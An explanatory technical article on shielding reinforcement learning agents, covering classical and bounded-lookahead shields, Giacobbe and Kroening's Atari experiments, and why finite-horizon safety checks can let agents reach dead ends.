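# Bounded-lookahead and on-the-fly shielding of reinforcement learning agents

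## What is a shield, and why would one look only a few steps ahead?

Shielding is a technique for keeping a reinforcement learning agent safe during and after training. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces any of the agent's actions that fail a safety check. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically how a system will behave.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward. Nothing in this process rules out harmful actions. The agent has to try actions to learn their effects, and a policy that scores well on average can still fail in a rare situation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem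 and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, lists the usual remedies. Designers can penalise unsafe actions in the reward, give the agent a separate cost to keep low, or block unsafe actions as they come up. The review focuses on blocking because that approach can come with a proof of safety.

### A drone on a grid

The review's running example is a delivery drone that flies over a city divided into squares, with columns numbered 1 to 6 and rows lettered A to F. Some squares hold buildings, and a wind blows from the southwest. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward. In the drone example, the states are the squares and the actions are moves north, east, south and west. If the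 drone flies north from 4A, it reaches 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind pushes it diagonally into 5B, which is a building.

A safety property states that something bad never happens. The simplest is "never enter an unsafe state", and for the drone the unsafe states are the squares with buildings. Rules that involve time can take the same form if the state also records some history. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which set out the classical shield, includes a gridworld with bombs on the floor, where the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. If the state includes a counter of consecutive steps on a bomb, the rule becomes "never enter a state in which the counter is three".

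### The classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks an action, then the environment picks any outcome the model allows, like an opponent trying to cause a crash. Probabilities don't matter in this game, so a gust that blows once a year counts as much as one that blows every minute. The winning region, *W*, is the set of states from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

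The computation of *W* runs backwards. It starts by marking the unsafe states. Next it marks every state in which, for each action the agent could take, the environment has some reply that leads to a marked state. In the part of the game that the review draws out, the drone can go north or east from 4A, and the wind can carry it into 5B either way, so 4A gets a mark although there is no building there. The procedure repeats until a pass adds nothing new. In the review's grid some marked squares lie three steps away from the crash that the wind can force. The unmarked states are the winning region, and the shield for a state *s* is then

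allowed(*s*) = { *a* : every state that can follow *a* in *s* lies in *W* }.

Every state in *W* has at least one such action, so a shielded agent that starts in *W* always has a safe action to take.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why the backward computation is useful. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres, which takes 93 to a permissible 99 but 94 to a forbidden 100. The tank is still safe at 94 litres, but an agent that opens the valve then may be unable to close it in time. The game used to compute this small shield has 602 states.

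The shield is also as permissive as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action carries a real chance of a later violation, however well the agent behaves afterwards. A more lenient shield would therefore be safe only if the agent were not in such an environment.

Shields for small problems can be computed quickly. The one for the 9 by 9 grid with the bombs took 2 seconds, and the one for a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds. In most of the experiments, the shielded agents also learned faster. The review reports a similar result for a drone sharing its grid with a hostile drone. The shielded agent never collided, and it settled on a good policy in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. However, the review lists slower learning as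 a possible drawback, and an agent that never sees danger may learn less about its task.

### A list of safe actions, or a correction

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues originally called preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, originally called "post-posed" shielding, the agent chooses first, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

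A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an input. Only some common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that won't be retrained, but it needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves that rule to the user and suggests the least risky action available, the safe action that the agent rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking.

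Corrections also make the learning signal ambiguous, because the agent chooses one action and receives the reward for another. Designers can penalize the rejected action or assign it the replacement's reward. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that in both cases the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Why the winning region gets out of reach

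The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, which grows quickly as vehicles or other variables are added. For example, several vehicles might move in turn on an open 9 by 9 grid. A state has to record where every vehicle is and whose turn it is, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018). With the agent and one other vehicle there are 81 × 81 × 2 = 13,122 states. A second other vehicle brings the total to about 1.6 million, a third to 172 million and a fourth to 17 billion. Adding a battery gauge with ten readings would make any of these totals ten times larger.

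Designers can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For the arcade game Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues kept the positions of the players but dropped the record of which dots remain, which cut one maze from roughly 10^50 states to 10^12. That was still far too many to analyse all at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and analysed the states one at a time. Even then, analysing the largest maze, with four ghosts, took about five and a half hours on a single processor thread.

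Splitting the problem up can help a lot where its structure permits. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt and Larsen (2024) give each agent its own small shield and use a proof rule that links the local guarantees to the global one. This cut the computation from hours to seconds in their case studies. Coarser models help too, but they group safe situations with unsafe ones, so the shield blocks more than it should.

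Verifying every state in advance is even harder for robots, because their states are continuous. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, notes that the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that many existing methods can handle only a few. A robot working in unfamiliar rooms also needs the positions of obstacles in its state, and these quickly use up the few dimensions such methods can handle.

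The field still has this problem. According to the 2025 review, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer released a tool to make shields usable for ordinary practitioners, but it lists every state explicitly, which they say restricts it to small state spaces.

A model can be hard to write as well as large. Pranger and Könighofer call writing one "a formidable challenge". They automated it for their own gridworlds, but for many systems no one can. An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits, which allow about 10^308 different contents. Most of these never occur in play, but no one has a list of those that do, and the rules of each game are hidden inside the emulator. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, concluded that complete models of these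 games were not available and that simplified ones were too hard to construct automatically. One can estimate a model from data instead, but in experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities allowed violations.

A wrong model undermines a shield's guarantee. The review by Könighofer and colleagues lists as a key point that this guarantee is "always relative to the world model". If the model lists a collision as harmless, the shield will permit it, and no shield can make a camera recognise an obstacle correctly. The same limit applies to the classical construction, where any play in which the environment does something the model excludes counts as a win for the agent. The proof covers nothing that happens after that point. A shield still needs a model because, as Alshiekh and colleagues argue, it must have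 some way of telling which actions are unsafe in which states. But the risk of a wrong model makes a method that needs less knowledge attractive.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Alternatively, while the agent runs, the shield can examine only the states the agent could reach soon, instead of classifying every state. The number of steps it examines is the horizon, *H*, counting the proposed action as the first step.

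The saving from looking only three moves ahead grows with the size of the grid. In three moves a vehicle can reach at most 25 squares, counting its own, so two vehicles can end up in at most 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of positions. The saving is modest on the 9 by 9 grid, which has 6,561 combinations in total. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares has a trillion, but the shield still has to consider at most 625. It often considers fewer, because it can ignore a vehicle more than six squares away, which cannot meet the agent within three moves each.

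The growth now comes with the horizon. With *n* actions available at each step, there are up to *n*^*H* sequences to try, and the shield has to repeat this work throughout operation, whereas the classical shield does its work once beforehand. The approach is therefore worthwhile only if a short lookahead is usually enough. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly, addressing settings in which planning a short time ahead can avoid many violations. In the water tank, for example, a three-second check would catch the mistake of opening the valve at 94 litres. A short lookahead may not be enough for a fast car heading for a cliff. If the car needs more steps to brake than the shield examines, it can pass every check and still reach a dead end, a state that is not yet a crash but from which a crash is no longer avoidable.

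Lookahead shields differ in what they need to know, and the differences decide where each can be used.

The method of Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues needs a model with explicit probabilities, including a description of how other agents tend to behave. It builds only the part of the model that is reachable from the current state. For each available action, it then computes how low the agent can keep the probability of a violation within the horizon if it takes that action. The method needs about as much knowledge as an offline probabilistic shield, but less computation.

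A simulator can take the place of a written model. Giacobbe and Kroening run the Atari emulator forward from the current state, observe the result, then roll back and try another sequence of actions. They need no equations or list of states, only a way to recognise an unsafe state. This suits games and software very well. For a physical robot, somebody has to supply the simulator, and the guarantee holds only relative to that simulator, just as the classical guarantee holds only relative to the model.

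Bastani's check needs a backup policy, a rule for bringing the system to safety when the shield overrules the learned policy. It also needs a model of how the system moves, which his version assumes is exact and deterministic. The shield simulates the learned policy's next action, then checks whether the backup policy could safely bring the system to rest from there within a fixed number of steps. It follows one path, whereas the other two methods search a whole tree, so its computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. The shield can be too cautious, because it rejects any action that the backup policy cannot recover from, even if a different manoeuvre would be safe.

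## How does a lookahead shield choose an action, and what did it do for Atari agents?

Giacobbe and Kroening built a shield for Atari games that looks ahead by running the emulator forward and then rolling it back. They called it a bounded-prescience shield because it predicts the future exactly, but only for a few steps. They used it on agents that were already trained.

At each step of a game, the agent receives a picture of the screen and picks one of 18 actions, including doing nothing. Its neural network gives every action a score, and an unshielded agent plays the action with the highest score. The scores also rank the other actions, and the shield uses this ranking when it has to find a replacement.

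### Playing ahead and rolling back

With a horizon of *H* steps, the shield does the following before each move:

1. Save the emulator's current state.
2. Let the learned policy play *H* steps in the emulator, and label each state along the way as safe or unsafe.
3. If all the states are safe, restore the saved state and play the policy's action for real.
4. If an unsafe state turns up, roll back and try other sequences of actions. Then play the highest-ranked action that begins at least one safe sequence of *H* steps.
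5. If no sequence of *H* steps is safe, play the policy's own action anyway.
6. Remember the unsafe sequences for later moves.

A sequence also counts as safe if the game ends early without reaching an unsafe state. The shield uses only the first action of the sequence it finds. After the real game advances one step, the shield repeats the procedure from the new state.

In the game Assault, for example, the player shoots at alien ships and loses a life if the gun overheats from too much firing. Suppose for simplicity that there are only three actions, which the agent always ranks in the order fire, move, wait. The next shot will overheat the gun unless the agent first goes two steps without firing. With *H* = 3, there are 27 possible action sequences.

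The shield first simulates the policy, which fires and immediately overheats the gun. That rules out all nine sequences that begin with "fire". The next action in the ranking is "move". The sequence "move, fire" also overheats the gun, but "move, move, fire" is safe, so the shield plays "move". At the next step, the agent selects "fire" again. The shield blocks it without another simulation, because it has already recorded that firing straight after the first move overheats the gun. The agent moves once more and can then fire.

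In the worst case, the shield has to try all *n*^*H* action sequences, which for 18 actions and a horizon of five means about 1.9 million for a single move. But unsafe states are fairly rare, and in most states the policy's own choices are safe for the next few steps, so the shield simulates only one sequence. Because the game and the policy are both deterministic, the shield has already simulated all but the last step of that sequence on the previous move. Most of the computation therefore happens when the policy's own choices would soon lead to an unsafe state.

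### Some safe continuation, or only safe continuations?

Giacobbe and Kroening define precisely what the shield achieves. A path is a sequence of states and actions that the game allows, and it is safe if every state on it has the label "safe". Let *Paths*(*s*, *H*) be the set of paths of length *H* from the state *s*, including shorter ones on which the game ends. A policy *π* has bounded safety with bound *H* if, in every state *s*,

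- some safe path in *Paths*(*s*, *H*) begins with the action *π*(*s*), or
- *Paths*(*s*, *H*) contains no safe path at all.

(The formal definition measures length in states and the algorithm measures it in steps, so the two can differ by one.)

The first condition requires one safe continuation. However, in the paper's introduction and published abstract, Giacobbe and Kroening describe the shield as choosing an action "whose traces are all labelled as safe". A trace is a path the game could take, so this rule is much stricter. In the Assault example, it would reject every action, even though the player only needs to hold fire for two steps. Firing overheats the gun immediately, and both "move" and "wait" have a continuation in which the agent fires too early.

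The formal definition is the better guide to what the shield does. It matches the step-by-step description of the algorithm and the conference poster, on which Giacobbe and Kroening write that the shield changes an action when it "unavoidably leads to unsafe state" within the horizon. Requiring only one safe continuation is reasonable as long as the shield stays on, because the shield can block the early shot when the agent tries to take it. If someone switched the shield off after one move, nothing would make the agent follow the safe continuation.

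The second condition covers states in which every path leads to a violation within *H* steps. In these states, any action vacuously satisfies the definition of bounded safety, even steering straight into the nearest enemy, because no alternative would keep the agent safe for *H* steps.

In this case, the shield returns control to the learned policy without trying to delay the violation or find the least harmful one. Choosing the longest safe path would delay the violation, which might occasionally help in a game with moving enemies and a limited simulation budget, but the definition doesn't require it. An agent can therefore satisfy bounded safety and still commit frequent violations, provided that each one was already unavoidable by the time it came within the horizon.

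### Forty-three rules for Atari games

To test the shield, Giacobbe and Kroening defined safety in Atari games by writing 43 properties by hand, covering about 30 games. The short abstract in the conference proceedings has 42. Many of the properties forbid losing a life. Others apply to a particular game. In Freeway, for example, a car must not hit the bird that crosses the road. Giacobbe and Kroening admit that their choice of properties is "highly subjective", but they believe that a highly reliable agent should satisfy all of them at all times.

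Each property needs a small program that labels states as safe or unsafe. For lost lives, the program checks the life counter that the emulator reports. In Boxing, the player loses a point for each hit the opponent lands and is knocked out after 100 hits, so the program adds up the lost points and marks the state as unsafe at −100. In principle the programs could read the console's memory instead, but working out what the bytes mean proved difficult even for simple properties.

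Overheating in Assault is harder to detect, because it costs a life just as an enemy shot does. The program has to check for pixels of particular colours in particular places on the screen. Labels of this type took the most work, and Giacobbe and Kroening consider them the most prone to mistakes. If the program misses overheating, the shield will let the agent overheat the gun, and the test will record the run as safe.

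The properties vary widely in difficulty. One of the Bowling properties counts anything other than a strike as a violation, so an agent must play almost perfectly to satisfy it. To make the results easier to interpret, Giacobbe and Kroening picked out two groups of properties that an agent should find easy to satisfy.

A property is shallow if an agent that reaches an unsafe state could always have stayed safe by acting differently during the previous ten frames. Avoiding overheating in Assault is a shallow property, since the player can stop firing one frame before the gun overheats.

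A property is minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of a human reference score. In the published abstract, a property is instead minimal if an agent playing at random satisfies it more than half the time. The Bowling property that forbids missing all the pins is minimal by both definitions. It is not shallow, however, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball reaches the end of the lane.

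On their poster, Giacobbe and Kroening list four properties in each group:

| Game | What counts as a violation | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | The gun overheats | Shallow |
| Double Dunk | The player steps out of bounds | Shallow |
| Gravitar | The ship runs out of fuel | Shallow |
| Seaquest | The submarine surfaces too early | Shallow |
| Bowling | The ball misses all the pins | Minimal |
| Boxing | The opponent knocks the player out | Minimal |
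| Boxing | The player loses the match | Minimal |
| Fishing Derby | The player fails to beat the opponent | Minimal |

The definition of a shallow property also determines how far ahead a shield has to search. An agent is in a dead end if it will reach an unsafe state whatever it does, and every state it passes through on the way is then a dead end too. If the way there could take ten frames or more, none of the last ten frames before the violation would offer an escape, and the property wouldn't be shallow. So for a shallow property, every dead end is less than ten frames from the violation, and a search that covers ten frames will always detect it in time. For other properties, a dead end can begin long before the violation is within the search horizon.

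### What the agents did without a shield

The study is now a historical record, since its agents use algorithms from 2015 to 2018. Giacobbe and Kroening collected 29 leading algorithms for Atari, ranked them by the number of games in which they were among the five best, and kept those for which they could find suitable trained agents. They added DQN, the deep Q-network that had made Atari a popular test for reinforcement learning. The other algorithms were A3C, Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN (the implicit quantile network, which estimates a whole distribution of future rewards where DQN estimates only the average). Some algorithms had more than one implementation, which brought the total to seven agents, although the published abstract reports on six.

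Each agent played each game from 30 starting conditions, which differed in how long the game ran before the agent took over. Nothing was random after that point, so one run per starting condition covered everything that could happen from it. An agent satisfied a property only if none of its 30 runs violated it.

Seven agents and 43 properties make 301 combinations, and the agent satisfied the property in 72 of them (24%). Twenty-four properties were violated by every agent. Only four held for all seven agents, and three of those were minimal. These four properties account for 28 of the 72 successes, and the other 44 are spread over the remaining 15 properties.

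The agents' failures didn't match what people find difficult. Some agents never lost a life in games where a person would find that hard, but all seven overheated the gun in Assault, which a person can avoid by watching the heat bar. Giacobbe and Kroening inspected individual runs and found agents that handled a dangerous situation correctly in one run but failed in a simple situation in another. Even implementations of the same algorithm differed noticeably in safety.

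Most combinations had violations in either all 30 runs or none, so the strictness of the 30-run standard made little difference, even though a single unlucky start is enough for a failure.

Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69 between reward and the share of safe runs, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. Giacobbe and Kroening attribute this to the training objective. Training increases the average reward, so a mistake that lowers the average reward only slightly may persist. Their shielding experiments give this explanation some support, because shielded agents scored only marginally higher than unshielded ones, which would give agents little incentive to learn to avoid these violations.

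### What five steps of lookahead repaired

Giacobbe and Kroening report detailed results for two agents, DQN and IQN, with a horizon of five steps. The agents played from the same 30 starting conditions, with no further training.

A shield with a horizon of only three steps was enough for both agents to satisfy every shallow property in all 30 runs, including the Assault property that every unshielded agent had violated. The poster reports the same result for every agent in the published version of the study. Shielded agents also satisfied some harder properties more often, mainly those they had already satisfied in most runs without the shield, where a few last-moment corrections could prevent the remaining violations.

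The results for the other properties were much worse. With DQN, 26 of the 43 properties had no safe runs with or without the shield, so well over half showed no improvement on this measure. With IQN, which had the most safe runs of any agent before shielding, the number was 21. Giacobbe and Kroening conclude that the shield improves the overall safety of all agents "across all games at minimal computational cost". The claim about safety is hard to reconcile with these numbers, and the claim about computation applies only to short horizons.

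These failures are consistent with the guarantee. Apart from possible errors in the labels, the shielded DQN agent had bounded safety with respect to all 43 properties, because the algorithm enforces it by construction. It still broke 26 of them in every run. Each time, the agent could no longer avoid the violation in the last few steps, and the second condition in the definition allows any action in that situation.

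The measure may hide some benefits, though, because it counts only runs with no violations at all. An agent that used to lose five lives per game and now loses one would score 0% both times. The charts don't show the number of violations per run, so they can't distinguish a shield that was useless for those properties from one that reduced violations without eliminating them. This is a considerable gap in the evidence for a property like "never lose a life", when episodes can last up to five minutes.

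In Bowling, the shield can't prevent a throw that misses all the pins, because the miss comes too long after the throw. By the time the miss is five steps away, the ball has been rolling for a long while and the player can't change its course. The shield would need a horizon of hundreds of frames to connect the miss with the throw, which is too long for trying action sequences one by one. An unshielded agent with ordinary skill avoids such throws because they earn nothing. Reward training therefore handles this property well and the shield can't handle it at all, which is roughly the opposite of overheating in Assault.

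### What the exact emulator hides

In these experiments, the shield ran its simulations on the same emulator that ran the game, an advantage few other systems would give it. The simulation showed exactly what would happen in the game if the agent played the same actions. The shield never had to allow for a gust of wind or an opponent making independent choices. Once a game has started, the enemies' moves are determined by the state of the console and the player's actions.

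Atari researchers often add randomness so that agents can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. Varying the starting conditions is a mild way of doing this, and it doesn't affect the shield's lookahead because the variation ends before the shield begins. Giacobbe and Kroening describe two other common methods that would interfere with the lookahead, though neither was used in the results above. With "sticky actions", the emulator repeats the previous action with some probability, often 25%, whatever the agent has just chosen. With random frame skips, it holds each action for three, four or five frames, with equal probability.

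With sticky actions, the shield can fail in the overheating gun example. When the agent has just fired and one more shot will overheat the gun, the shield chooses "wait". This is the best choice available, but with probability 25% the emulator repeats the previous shot instead, and the agent loses a life. To prevent this, the shield would have to step in earlier, while the gun can still fire an extra shot without overheating.

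The definition of bounded safety doesn't account for this problem, because it requires only that a safe path exists, and a path can include any transition with a probability above zero. In a deterministic game this is harmless, because the agent's actions determine the path and the agent can follow any safe path. With sticky actions, there is a path on which "wait" takes effect and the gun stays cool, so "wait" satisfies the definition, and would do so even if the action failed 99 times in 100.

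A workable shield has to take account of how likely outcomes are, because requiring safety under every possible outcome is too demanding. With random frame skips, each action has three possible outcomes, so a search over 18 actions has 54 branches per step. Five steps then give about 459 million sequences, compared with 1.9 million if each action had only one outcome. With sticky actions, the emulator could in theory repeat a shot any number of times in a row, so a single shot from a cold gun might, with some tiny probability, continue until the gun overheats. To rule that out, the shield would have to forbid firing entirely, which is unworkable in a shooting game.

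A shield also can't save the state of a physical system, such as a moving car, try an action, and then restore the state. It would have to depend on the accuracy of a separate simulator. The Atari results are best read as showing what a short lookahead can do when its predictions are perfect. The same search would probably do worse with less accurate predictions.

### Later uses of the safety labels

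Giacobbe and Kroening released their code with versions of the games that label safety violations for any agent that plays them. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, later used these labels for Assault and Seaquest. They measured how many violations an agent commits while it learns, rather than whether a finished agent is safe. For Assault, they combined two of the rules, so that a state is unsafe if a laser hits the player or the gun overheats. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has a limited supply of oxygen. They wrote a more elaborate rule for when the submarine may surface, which treats surfacing with a diver aboard as unsafe if plenty of oxygen remains.

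A second paper from the same year, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), extended the tests to five games and turned on sticky actions, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action and four frames per action. It also simplified the Seaquest rule so that the submarine may surface whenever it has a diver aboard. Ordinary agents often committed violations during training. Over 10 million steps in Seaquest, IQN committed 53,516 violations and Rainbow 67,101. In Kung-Fu Master, where losing energy counts as a violation, Rainbow committed 612,762. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between agents mean little.

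Goodall and Belardinelli left the bounded-prescience shield out of these experiments because they judged it too unwieldy to run throughout training. They instead used shields based on learned models, which can simulate the future with less computation but less accurately. The study therefore does not directly compare the two approaches on the same labels. Such a comparison would have been informative for the shallow properties, where five steps of exact lookahead had already been enough.

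More recently, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested two Seaquest rules that cover sequences of states rather than single states. Under one rule, once the submarine has left the surface, it may come up again only with a diver aboard, and it must never run out of oxygen or let an enemy hit it. The other requires the submarine to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Checking this deadline requires a step counter, like the one for the robot and the bombs. A five-step search can detect that time is running out too late for the submarine to get back, for example when it is still ten steps below the surface.

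## What does safety over a finite horizon promise, and how can an agent still be trapped?

A Seaquest submarine that needs ten steps to surface but has oxygen for only nine is in a dead end, even though it has not broken a rule yet. A lookahead shield can let an agent reach such a state, because an action that passes the check now may lead to a state in which no action passes. A series of nested sets shows where the guarantee ends.

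### The nested sets

Let *V*(0) be the set of safe states. For every *k* ≥ 0, let

*V*(*k* + 1) = { *s* in *V*(0) : some action in *s* leads only to states in *V*(*k*) }.

So *V*(*k*) contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for *k* more steps, whatever the environment does. An agent that can stay safe for four steps can also stay safe for three, so each set lies inside the one before it:

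*V*(0) ⊇ *V*(1) ⊇ *V*(2) ⊇ … ⊇ *W*.

The winning region *W* lies inside every *V*(*k*), because an agent in *W* can stay safe for any number of steps. In a finite model, each pass either removes at least one state or changes nothing, so the sets eventually stop shrinking, and the final set is *W*. This is the same backward computation that the classical shield uses, which after *k* passes has marked exactly the states outside *V*(*k*).

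With a horizon of *H*, a shield has *H* − 1 steps left to check after the proposed action, so it uses the rule

allowed(*s*) = { *a* : every state that can follow *a* in *s* lies in *V*(*H* − 1) }.

The classical shield uses the same rule with *W* in place of *V*(*H* − 1). *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes classical shielding as resembling bounded shielding with an infinite horizon.

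### Where the induction fails

The classical guarantee holds by induction, because every allowed action leads back into *W*, where another allowed action is always available.

With a bounded shield, the argument fails at the second step. Suppose the agent takes an allowed action and arrives in a state *s*′. The shield guarantees that *s*′ is in *V*(*H* − 1). To allow another action, however, the shield needs one that again leads only to states in *V*(*H* − 1), and such an action exists only if *s*′ is in *V*(*H*), which may be a smaller set. If *s*′ is in *V*(*H* − 1) but not in *V*(*H*), the agent can still stay safe for *H* − 1 steps, but no action passes the shield's *H*-step check.

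Unlike the classical shield, a bounded shield does not in general have recursive feasibility, the property that if a safe choice exists now, one will also exist at the next step. Könighofer and colleagues warn that the finite horizon of their own online shields may let the agent reach situations in which every available action is likely to lead to a violation.

Control engineers have known about this problem for decades. They call *W* the maximal controlled invariant set. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, credit the shrinking sequence of sets to Dimitri Bertsekas. They point out that the sequence can approximate *W* as closely as one likes and still be of little use, because in general none of its sets yields a controller that keeps the system safe forever. Stopping the computation early gives a set that contains dead ends as well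 as *W*.

The opposite approach starts from a small set of states in which the system can certainly stay, and grows it outwards. The system can also stay within each intermediate set, so the growing can stop at any time. Terminal safe sets, in which a backup policy can keep the system forever, repair bounded shields on the same principle.

### The conveyor belt

Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the problem with a cartoon of a robot in a gridworld. A conveyor belt five cells long ends in a vat of acid, and the robot looks only two cells ahead, so it can't tell that the belt leads to the acid. A second version of the cartoon adds another vat with no belt in front of it, which the robot can avoid with the same lookahead.

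To work out which horizon would be enough, suppose stepping onto the belt puts the robot on cell 1, and the belt then carries it one cell further each step. The robot can't get off. Counting the step onto the belt, it is on cell 5 after five steps and in the acid after six. On the floor beside the belt, it can wait safely forever.

| Horizon *H* | Belt cells in *V*(*H* − 1) | Does the shield let the robot step on? | Where the shield first finds no safe action |
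|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | Yes | Cell 5, one step from the acid |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Yes | Cell 4, two steps from the acid |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | Yes | Cell 3, three steps from the acid |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Yes | Cell 2, four steps from the acid |
| 5 | 1 | Yes | Cell 1, five steps from the acid |
| 6 or more | None | No | Nowhere, because the robot stays on the floor |

With a horizon of 5, the shield detects the danger as soon as the robot is on the belt, which is one step too late. Increasing the horizon from 1 to 5 gives an earlier warning but doesn't prevent any accidents. The warning is useful only if something outside the model can act on it, such as a person with an emergency stop button.

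All of these shields satisfy Giacobbe and Kroening's definition of bounded safety, which accepts any action once the acid is unavoidable within the horizon.

### When a bounded shield is as good as the classical one

If *V*(*H* − 1) = *V*(*H*), the bounded shield and the classical shield are identical. By definition, every state in *V*(*H*) has an action that leads only to states in *V*(*H* − 1). Since the two sets are equal, an agent in *V*(*H* − 1) always has an action guaranteed to keep it there. It can therefore stay there forever, so *V*(*H* − 1) lies inside *W*. But *W* always lies inside *V*(*H* − 1), so *V*(*H* − 1) = *W*, and both shields allow the same actions in every state. On the conveyor belt, *V*(*H* − 1) and *V*(*H*) are first equal at *H* = 6, where *V*(5) and *V*(6) both contain only the floor.

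The condition is hard to check. The direct way is to compute both sets over the whole state space, which lookahead was meant to avoid. Anyone who could do that would have *W* and could use the classical shield instead.

Checking the shield's decisions in a few states is not enough. For the robot on the floor, the shield makes the same decision at horizons 1 through 5, then a different one at 6. A designer who lengthened the horizon until the decision stopped changing would stop too early. Strictly, the agent needs only that no state it can reach lies in the gap between *V*(*H* − 1) and *V*(*H*). This condition is weaker, but checking it still means examining every reachable state.

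A similar problem arises in bounded model checking, a method that searches a hardware or software design for errors that can occur within *k* steps. A search that finds nothing proves the design correct only if *k* is at least the completeness threshold, a number of steps within which an error must occur if the design has one at all. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues show in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* that finding the smallest such threshold is at least as hard as checking the design completely. The smallest threshold is zero if the design is correct and otherwise equals the length of the shortest path to an error, so knowing it would reveal whether the design is correct.

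They therefore settle for upper bounds based on the shape of the state graph. For a simple safety property, the greatest distance from a starting state to any reachable state is enough. But these bounds can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state.

In practice, the claim that a horizon is long enough usually rests on domain knowledge. Someone has to know, from physics or the rules of the task, how much time can pass between a violation becoming unavoidable and actually happening.

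### Assuming that trouble comes soon

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) turns this kind of knowledge into a formal assumption for deterministic systems. The paper calls dead ends "irrecoverable" states and assumes that there is a number *H*\* such that, from any of these states, every sequence of *H*\* actions reaches a violation.

In terms of the nested sets, the assumption means *V*(*H*\*) = *W*. A shield then needs a horizon of *H*\* + 1, because the action that enters the dead end also counts as a step. On the conveyor belt, *H*\* is 5, so the shield needs a horizon of 6. Thomas and colleagues likewise write that the horizon should ideally exceed *H*\*.

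For a finite, deterministic model, some *H*\* always exists. An agent in a dead end can never return to a state it has already visited, since it could then repeat the loop forever without a violation. The number of safe states is therefore an upper limit on *H*\*, though usually too large to be useful. The length of the longest path without a repeated state would be a tighter limit, but Clarke and colleagues note that finding it is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large graph. In practice, *H*\* is useful only if it is known and small.

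Thomas and colleagues use braking to motivate the assumption. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop will hit them within its stopping time, so the stopping time limits how long the dead end can last. A car that is travelling at 30 metres per second and can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs five seconds to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, *H*\* is at most 50. A horizon of ten steps would be enough only up to about 20 kilometres per hour. Stopping on ice would take much longer, so a designer has to know the worst road surface as well as the top speed.

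Falling also seems to fit, since a robot that has lost its balance usually hits the ground soon, but continuous states complicate this. Suppose that a robot's lean doubles at each step, that its motor can then correct the lean by at most 1 degree, and that it counts as fallen beyond 4 degrees. At exactly 1 degree, the motor can just hold it. A robot leaning 1.01 degrees will fall after nine steps even if the motor corrects as much as it can, and one leaning 1.0001 degrees will fall after 15. The closer the lean is to 1 degree, the longer the robot takes to fall, so no *H*\* covers every case. The sets never stop shrinking, because *V*(*k*) contains every lean of up to 1 + 3/2^*k* degrees.

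The consequences are mild in this example, because a shield with a horizon of ten wrongly accepts only leans between 1 and about 1.006 degrees. The robot can still fall if its learned policy keeps pushing it towards the limit, as a policy trained for speed might. For linear systems, Rungger and Tabuada propose requiring a small margin at every pass of the computation. If the robot must always be able to land 0.1 degrees inside the previous set, five passes give a limit of 0.997 degrees, and the motor can hold the robot indefinitely from any lean up to that limit. But this again requires a computation over the whole state space.

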